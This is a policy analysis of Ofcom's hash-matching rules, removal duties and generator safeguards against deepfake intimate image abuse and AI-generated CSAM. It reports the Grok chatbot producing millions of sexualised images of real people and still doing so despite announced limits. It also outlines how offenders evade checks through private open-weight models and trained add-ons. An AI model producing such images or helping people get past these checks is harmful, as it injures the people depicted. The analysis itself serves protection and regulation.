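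The measure applies to services on which people can generate, upload or share pictures or videos that other users may see. It covers any such service at high risk of intimate image abuse if the service is mainly for pornography, is for storing or sharing files, or has more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. It also covers services at medium risk if they have more than 7 million monthly British users, the threshold for a "large" service in Ofcom's codes.

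On those services, the check covers only what users communicate publicly. The table applies these rules to some imaginary services.

| Service | Monthly British users | Risk | Does the measure apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography site with users' uploads | 20,000 | High | Yes, whatever its size |
| Social network with a generator that posts to a public feed | 10 million | Medium | Yes, including to the generated pictures |
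| Generator with a public gallery | 900,000 | High | Yes, for the gallery |
| Generator with a public gallery | 300,000 | High | No, unless it is mainly for pornography |
| Generator that shows results only to the person who asked | 10 million | High | No |

The word "generated" in Ofcom's text therefore matters less than it might seem to. Someone can make a fake in private on a standalone generator, save it and post it somewhere else, and only the other website has to check it. (Parliament has separately banned nudification tools.)

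Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) includes a parallel measure for search engines. It applies to every large general search service, regardless of risk, and covers the pictures and videos that British users can see in the results. Bing did much the same thing voluntarily in its trial.

### What a covered service has to do

Within a reasonable time of introducing hash matching, a service should analyse everything already public on it. It should analyse new pictures before other people can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards. Analysing existing content catches old posts, which Thiel noticed platforms miss if they check only at upload.

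If a platform checks a picture only when it is posted, however, the picture could stay up after the victim adds its hash to the list. Ofcom expects the list to be updated regularly, but it does not expressly ask platforms to compare old posts with new hashes. A conscientious platform would do so anyway, since it can store the hash of each post and comparing hashes takes little computation.

Ofcom expects perceptual hashing for photographs, and accepts exact matching for videos if the database has nothing better. Its definition of perceptual hashing for search engines excludes any technology that uses machine learning to compare pictures. This seems to rule out embeddings such as SSCD, which missed far fewer altered copies than PDQ in Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests. A search engine could use embeddings alongside PDQ, or try to persuade Ofcom that they are an equally effective alternative,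 but the definition gives companies a reason to stay with older methods.

When a public picture first matches an unverified hash, the service should review the picture. It has to do this again if it changes its match threshold, because Ofcom counts a match as the first one if it is the first "at that configuration of the technology". This is sensible because a looser threshold can make a reliable entry start matching unrelated pictures. But each change creates extra work, which may discourage a service from experimenting with thresholds.

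Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) allows automated technology, not only human reviewers, to determine whether a matched picture is intimate. A nudity classifier could quickly reject a match if the picture shows a sand dune or a catalogue page without lingerie, and let the match stand if it shows an actual nude.

Ofcom sets no fixed proportion of the remaining matches that people must review. More review is appropriate where the service has chosen a loose threshold or uses unverified hashes, and where a mistake would do more damage. Ofcom's example is a user who would lose income, which is a real danger for performers who sell their own pictures. Less review may be appropriate if review would delay removing a harmful picture and the service has good reason to trust its matches. The service should also consider how quickly it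 could reverse a mistake.

A company that applied Ofcom's reasoning to its image generator would have little need to review refused outputs, but would want a person to review the case before it suspended an account.

### Precision and recall without a target

Ofcom asks services to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, but does not specify one. Suppose users upload 100 copies of listed pictures in a week. At a strict threshold, the service finds 70 of them and wrongly matches 2 other pictures, so its recall is 70% and its precision is 97%. At a looser threshold, it finds 85 and wrongly matches 60 other pictures, so its recall rises to 85% and its precision falls to 59%.

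Which threshold is better depends mostly on what happens after a match. If moderators quickly recognise most of the 60 mistakes, the looser threshold protects more victims with little harm to other users. If the service removes every match automatically, it wrongly removes 60 images to find 15 more abusive ones. Ofcom therefore tells services to consider how common the abuse is, what share of their matches are wrong and how good they are at noticing the wrong ones.

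Under the code, services should reconsider the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how they struck it. These records could become the best evidence of how StopNCII's hashes perform in practice, but services don't have to publish them. Outsiders may learn very little unless Ofcom releases a summary.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because moderators can check the matches. To measure recall, the service has to find pictures that its system missed. Ofcom suggests using user reports, complaints and stratified samples, which take more pictures from the groups most likely to contain abuse. A simple random sample would be impractical on most services. If listed pictures were as rare as the known CSAM in Thorn's data, a moderator would have to check hundreds of thousands of files, on average, to find one.

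Recall is a poor measure of how well a platform catches deepfake abuse as a whole. Ofcom counts content as a missed match only if the technology, as configured, was meant to detect it, so a new fake that nobody has listed does not count. A platform could therefore report 100% recall even if most of the abusive fakes on it were new and stayed up until somebody complained.

Ofcom partly makes up for this by asking any service that becomes aware of an abusive picture to take reasonable steps to get the picture's hash onto every database the service uses. Currently only the person shown in a picture can submit it to StopNCII, so the service may have to keep the hash in its own database until SWGfL's planned system for verified reports is ready. Hashes added through that system would be verified and could also protect victims who have no copy of the fake to submit.

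### The first months of enforcement

Ofcom began checking compliance before the measure took effect. By late October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were installing StopNCII's system, while several others had blocked British users instead, which avoids enforcement in Britain but leaves the pictures available elsewhere. Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites and plans to contact more small services.

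The programme focuses on pornography and messaging services. On messaging services, the measure can apply only to public parts such as open channels, so it will not detect a former partner's picture sent to a private group. It is too early to judge the results, and Ofcom has not published how many pictures the newly connected services have matched.

Ofcom's main promise to victims is that they will have to report a picture only once. Jess Smith, an online safety official at Ofcom, told ITV News that the hash can then go to every site covered by the recommendation, so victims do not have to trawl the internet. Survivors in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* were less impressed, and one said that the responsibility should lie with the sites and their moderators.

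Reporting a picture once is much better than reporting it to fifty sites. But somebody still has to know that the picture exists, have a copy and find StopNCII. The sites that ignore complaints today are also the most likely to ignore a hash list. The duty to add newly discovered pictures partly meets the survivor's request.

### Child abuse images that nobody has hashed

Under rules that Ofcom finalised on 16 November 2026, large platforms will have to search for child sexual abuse images that nobody has seen or hashed before. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Like the measure on intimate images, they apply only to content that users share publicly, so they don't cover private generators either.

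Hash matching will expand at the same time. Pornography sites will have to compare pictures with lists of known CSAM, according to the British government press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (DCMS, 2026). The IWF welcomed both changes, calling hash matching "tried and trusted" and saying it was pleased that services would also have to act against material that is not on any list.

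Ofcom considered similar rules for fraud but dropped them because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images. It plans to consult on other harms next year. A comparable rule for adults' intimate images would raise the problem of consent, which does not arise when classifying CSAM.

Platforms will also have to permanently ban adults who share CSAM. Ofcom allows exceptions for victims, and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted pictures, partly because someone could send CSAM to harass another person. Companies that run image generators should make similar exceptions for the same reason.

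Private and encrypted services remain a separate problem. Ofcom says it has no power to make companies scan people's own devices. It can order a company to look for CSAM in private messages with accredited software, but it has not announced any accredited tools.

### Removal within 48 hours

Removal duties apply after somebody has posted and reported a picture. The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Act covers synthetic pictures of real people as well as photographs.

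A literal reading of "identical" would let a platform look only for files with the same cryptographic hash, which is much less than Ofcom asks. A copy that another website had compressed could then stay up. Courts may read the word more broadly. Either way, a platform that already has the reported picture can compute its perceptual hash with almost no extra effort and use it to find altered copies too.

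Britain has passed its own 48-hour removal rule. Ofcom expects the rule, together with hash matching and the ban on nudification tools, to "make a material difference in protecting women and girls online". In September it said it would consult by the end of 2026 on how to reflect the rule in its codes.

Both removal duties start with a report, so they cannot help anyone who does not know that a picture is online. Two days is also a long time for a fake that is spreading through a school. Hash matching complements removal because a platform that has taken a picture down can block the next copy at upload, without another report.

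Neither duty does much to stop fake images from being generated. The American one applies to services that mainly provide a place for users to publish their own content, which probably excludes a standalone generator. A generator that shows a fake only to the person who requested it also has no public post to take down. The victim can report the image only after it has left the service that made it.

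## How deepfake abuse is made and how much of it a hash check could reach

A hash check inside a generator can prevent a fake only if the maker starts from a picture on the hash list or produces a near-copy of one. Researchers and hotlines describe four main routes: altering an ordinary photograph with a nudification tool, asking a mainstream service with weak limits to do much the same, running an open-weight model on a private computer, and editing a picture that was already intimate or abusive. Nobody seems to have counted deepfake abuse by route, so the evidence comes from surveys, hotlines and news reports that each cover a different part of it.

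### Ordinary photographs and people the victim knows

Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, link nudification tools mostly to two situations: children making fakes of other children, and offenders blackmailing children with fake nudes. The paper collects three figures from other organisations:

- One in ten minors in a survey by Thorn knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children.
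- In a survey of law enforcement professionals, 56% had come across nudification tools used on minors.
- Offenders threatened children with fabricated sexual images in 11% of the reports of financial blackmail that described the offender's tactics.

None of these figures is a rate of abuse. If one boy makes one fake at a school of a thousand, hundreds of pupils may truthfully say they know of a case. The police figure is a share of officers, not of cases, and the blackmail figure leaves out reports that were vague about tactics.

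Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, found that 25% of vulnerable children had some experience with a nude deepfake, compared with 11% of other children. Teenage boys were twice as likely as girls to report such experience. But "experience" here can mean things as different as being shown a fake on a friend's phone and being the person in it.

News reports give a better idea of who makes the fakes. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the pictures. In Romania, one student made fakes of 11 classmates. In South Korea in 2024, fakes circulated in organised Telegram networks that covered more than 200 schools and universities, as well as the military. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims there, and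 more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers.

Cases with many victims are more likely to reach the police and newspapers than a single fake on one phone, so these reports probably overstate the typical number of victims. They are more reliable about the source pictures. A classmate can make a fake from an ordinary photograph, including one he takes at school, so he does not need a leaked nude.

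### What under-18s report

The most useful count of victims comes from Report Remove, the British service for under-18s. Since 2025, children who use it have been able to say whether they believe a picture of them is a fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives these figures:

| | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
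|---|---|---|
| Reports with at least one picture the child believed was fake | 397 | 420 |
| Of these, reports that analysts confirmed as CSAM | 221 | 268 |

The reports therefore arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. In 2025 they made up 21% of everything children sent to the service, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Analysis of Report Remove*. The share for 2026 is harder to establish. Reports of sexual blackmail also passed their 2025 total by mid-2026, so part of the increase may come from more children using the service.

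Analysts confirm that a picture is illegal but don't confirm that it is fake. A child might call a real picture fake out of embarrassment, or might not realise that a blackmailer has altered one. The count also leaves out children who never heard about the fake or the service, and it covers only Britain.

The other 79% of reports also matter for a hash list, because most of the pictures that worry these children seem to be real, and the lists were built for real images. Once an analyst confirms a fake, its hash can go on the IWF's list too.

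### Grok

The largest measured case involved a mainstream service and mostly adults. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available inside his social network, X. A feature launched on 29 December 2025 let users have Grok alter photographs of real people, and Grok posted the results on X. One user turned a girl's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Others did the same with photographs of politicians and singers.

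The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of its image posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, included men and children and studied 11 days, in which Grok made 4.6 million images. It sorted a sample of 20,000 of these with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all.

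The two estimates are compatible, since the newspaper counted only women and tried not to overcount. Neither measures how many of the people shown had consented. Some users will have edited pictures of themselves or of people who don't exist.

The CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000, is much less certain because it comes from only 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age add further uncertainty.

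An earlier estimate by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, put Grok's output in December at roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). The CCDH's estimate works out at about 190 a minute. Copyleaks may have counted a narrower kind of image, and its analysis could have covered at most the first days of the feature.

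Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Reuters found that, despite these limits, Grok made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

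X was also slow to remove images Grok had already made. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still up. Engadget reports that even after X deleted a post, anyone with the direct address of the image file could still open it. Hash matching would have helped, because X could have searched its stored files for every copy of a picture it had taken down.

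Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X from accounts they controlled. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore pursue X, where the pictures appeared, more easily than xAI, whose model made them.

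The case was still open at Ofcom's last update, on 14 October. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could reach some age-restricted pornography, and X had fixed this. Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them, so that it could concentrate on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and CSAM. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which tells a company that it appears to have broken the law. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

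A hash check on uploads would have made almost no difference to the number of sexualised images Grok produced. The known source pictures were ordinary ones, like the selfie. In Thorn's data from ordinary platforms, about one file in 285,000 matched a hash of known CSAM. If the pictures people gave Grok had matched at the same rate, a check would have stopped about 16 of the 4.6 million images. Applying that rate to Grok is a guess, because it comes from different services and a different hash list. But even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, the check would have stopped only about 16,000 images, or about half a percent of the sexualised ones.

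Victims could not have kept up by adding the generated images to a hash list either. Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, while StopNCII's list took around four years to reach 2 million.

### Private models and existing abuse pictures

In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. They placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images where analysts recorded the child's sex.

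Analysts found 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first six months of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 they had found in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Most showed girls and children aged 7 to 13, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which cites an article in The Guardian. Some of the children were under two, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026).

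These numbers are still small beside the 514,831 images and videos that Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessors reviewed for the hash list in 2025. They also cover only what analysts found, which depends on where they looked. The IWF cannot see pictures that stay on an offender's computer or travel through encrypted networks. It probably also counts some fakes as photographs, since analysts can sometimes recognise a synthetic picture only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened.

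The offenders whom IWF analysts watch on dark web forums prefer open-weight models, which they can run offline. They warn each other against cloud services, where a company could trace what they do, and some forums ban members who try to use such services. This is good evidence about experienced offenders who care a great deal about anonymity, but weak evidence about a fifteen-year-old with a phone, who will probably use whatever app is easiest.

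Some fakes start from pictures of real abuse. Since 2023, the IWF has documented how offenders alter pictures of victims its analysts know, often to make the pictures more extreme, or use AI to sharpen old, blurry ones. Other offenders train add-ons to a model. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models on offer, including some that reproduced the likeness of identified victims, child actors or young athletes. One victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have used the pictures of her abuse to train free add-ons that anyone can download.

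For adults, there seems to be no comparable count of how often people edit a real intimate picture instead of an ordinary one. StopNCII never sees the pictures, so its case numbers don't measure this.

### What would be on a list when the fake is made

For each route, the table covers the three checks in a generator and the later check when somebody uploads the result to a platform. It assumes that the company running each hosted service has chosen to install the checks.

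| Route | Training-data scan | Input check | Output check | Later check at upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, nudification tool | No effect on new fakes | No match | No match | Only after someone lists the fake |
| Ordinary photograph, mainstream service | No effect on new fakes | No match | No match | Only after someone lists the fake |
| Written request for a fake of a real person | Prevents copies of listed pictures, not new fakes | No picture to check | A match only if the model copies a listed picture | Only after someone lists the fake |
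| Open-weight model on a private computer | Prevents copies until the user trains the model further | Absent | Absent | Only after someone lists the fake |
| Listed picture edited on a hosted service | No effect | **Match** | Match if the edit is small | Match if the edit is small |
| Listed picture edited on a private computer | No effect | Absent | Absent | Match if the edit is small |
| Add-on trained on listed pictures on a company's servers | No effect | **Match**, when the customer uploads them | Occasional match | Only after someone lists the fake |
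| Listed fake uploaded for further changes | No effect | **Match** | Match if the edit is small | Match if the edit is small |

Every "match" also requires the copy's hash to be close enough to the original's, which may not be the case if someone has cropped the image. The first two rows have the same entries but differ in practice, because a mainstream company might install a check if a regulator or its customers demanded one, while the operator of a nudification tool has no reason to.

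The scan of training data does little in any row because a model can combine a person's likeness with nudity it learned elsewhere.

Real intimate pictures appear in the table only if they are listed. If a man has a nude photograph of his former partner and she has never used StopNCII, the input check treats it like an ordinary photograph. Most victims of intimate image abuse have probably never used the service, so this gap may be as large as the one for clothed photographs.

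### What the input check is good for

Suppose the former partner did list the photograph, and the man uploads it to a service that turns still pictures into short videos. The service refuses if it has an input check, but otherwise it gives him a video of her doing something she never did.

StopNCII can match only exact copies of videos, so a later check would not match the new video to anything on the list. She would have to find out about the video and submit it separately. Of the four checks, only the input check can use her original entry to stop it.

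The check should work equally well on sharpened copies of old abuse pictures, because sharpening hardly changes a picture's layout. It could also catch an offender using pictures like Olivia's to train an add-on, if the training ran on a company's servers. Once someone has added a fake to the hash list, the check can stop others from uploading it to make a more extreme version.

Checking uploads would be a real improvement for victims whose pictures already circulate. In a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, nearly 70% constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the pictures, and two-thirds named the endless circulation as a central source of their trauma. Megan, a survivor whose abuse happened more than a decade ago, fears that someone could alter the pictures to make it look as if she had enjoyed it.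 An upload check would block some of the easiest ways to do that.

The cost is modest, especially for a company that already uses the lists on its social network.

### Why most fakes would still get through

The first fake of a person is a new image, and the second usually is too. When a boy makes a fake nude from a classmate's profile picture, neither picture is on any hash list. If she gets a copy of the fake and adds its hash to a list, the input check might stop him from using the same profile picture again. But he can use another photograph of her, and there may be hundreds.

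A separate list, used only by image generators, could let people register their ordinary photographs too. A woman could then add her public profile pictures before any abuse happened. This would catch the abuse that takes the least effort, but it would be easy to misuse, since a stranger could register a company's catalogue or a politician's portrait. It would also miss any picture she forgot or that somebody else took, and she would find it hard to edit her own pictures with a generator.

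Checks are harder to impose on private computers, because nobody can require one in a program that a person has already downloaded. The offenders on the forums have mostly left hosted services. That is partly a success, because the fear of being traced evidently keeps some of them off services with far more computing power. An input check might add a little to that fear, but it would mainly affect people who are careless or don't know the lists exist.

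The input check helps with three of the eight routes in the table, but those three could easily account for less than 1% of fakes of adults, given how many people Grok's users digitally undressed using ordinary photographs. The share is probably higher for CSAM, because offenders have large collections of known pictures and the hash lists are much longer, but most of that editing may take place on private computers.

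### Nudity classifiers

Unlike a hash list, a classifier can catch a fake that nobody has seen before. It would stop most explicit results from nudification on any service that ran it. A service that bans nudity altogether loses only lawful nudes, which some artists and other adults want, but many companies already accept that loss.

The Grok case exposed a weakness of classifiers that look only for nudity. Several of the best-known pictures showed people in bikinis, and a classifier for bare skin or genitals might let them through. A company could train one to detect sexualised pictures more broadly. The technology exists, since the CCDH used AI in much this way to help sort its 20,000 images. But the broader the category, the more harmless swimwear pictures the filter will block.

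A classifier also cannot tell a fake of a real woman from a picture of an invented one. A service that allows adult content would have to combine it with a tool that recognises who is shown, or at least what the user uploaded.

### Refusing to undress real people

A generator can refuse any request to make a person in an uploaded photograph nude or more sexual. This rule doesn't require identifying the person, and it applies even to the first fake. It would have covered most of the Grok pictures described above, including those of people in bikinis, and is roughly the rule X announced on 14 January.

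Such a rule has modest drawbacks. A swimwear shop could not dress its model in next season's range, and a woman could not edit her own holiday photograph in the same way. The company could make exceptions for verified businesses, but users could lie to qualify for them. By default, the rule should apply even if the user claims to have consent, since anyone can tick a box that says the person agreed.

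Reuters' results show that announcing the rule is not enough. The model, or a filter in front of it, has to recognise every way of asking, even when the request sounds harmless. Written requests that name a person but include no upload need a separate rule.

Companies can find out how often their refusals fail by trying to get round them before release. This is harder for CSAM because the test itself could produce illegal pictures. Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that American companies have no federal protection when they do such tests. The British government has moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF test models. If these bodies publish failure rates, outsiders will be able to compare services for the first time.

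### Matching faces that people have enrolled

In this approach, a person who fears abuse gives a few photographs of their face to a trusted organisation, which turns them into a numerical template. Generators then refuse to make sexual pictures of anyone whose face matches it. One enrolment would cover every photograph of that person, including ones taken later. It would also remove the worst obstacle in StopNCII, because the victim would not need to have a copy of the fake or even know it exists.

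The number of false matches grows with the number of people enrolled, as it does with the size of a hash list. If two unrelated faces matched once in a million comparisons, and two million people had enrolled, an average face would falsely match two of them. That would be intolerable if every match led to a refusal, but it would matter much less if the service checked faces only in sexual requests, because false matches would then block only sexual pictures of people, real or invented, who look like someone enrolled.

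Privacy is the greater problem. A leaked face template is much worse than a leaked PDQ hash, because it can identify a person in any photograph and nobody can change their face. The list would consist largely of people who fear abuse. If the service refused a woman's picture, a former partner could also learn that she had enrolled. Refusing everyone's pictures in the same way would prevent this, but the service would then have little need for the list.

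People would also have to enrol before the abuse. Actors, politicians and people with threatening ex-partners might, but few of the 20 girls in Spain would have thought of it. A service that refuses to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph protects all of them without a database. Enrolment makes more sense on services that allow adult content, or for written requests, where the service has no photograph to show that the person is real.

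### Banning the tools

Laws against nudification tools deal with operators that would never install a check voluntarily. The British government announced its ban in December 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025), and Parliament has since passed it. An EU ban, which also covers AI-generated CSAM, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European Commission and national authorities enforce it together under the AI Act.

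A ban limited to tools meant for undressing people would affect lawful users very little, because such tools have few legitimate uses. It can make these tools harder to find, advertise and pay for, which should matter most to teenagers who would not look for long. But a site can move to a country without a ban, and a general image editor that can also undress people is harder to define in law. Grok, for example, was a general chatbot with a weak limit on such edits.

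Enforcement is also slow, and an anonymous operator abroad may never respond to a regulator. Even with X, a large company that does respond, Ofcom had not reached a provisional finding nine months after opening its case.

Britain has an offence for AI models made to produce CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation describes the proposal as covering anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies such a model, and InternetUA reports a maximum sentence of five years for developing one. Because possession is enough, the offence applies to a model on a private computer, which no filter can reach. The police still have to find the computer, and no equivalent offence covers an ordinary open-weight model that someone uses to make fakes of adults.
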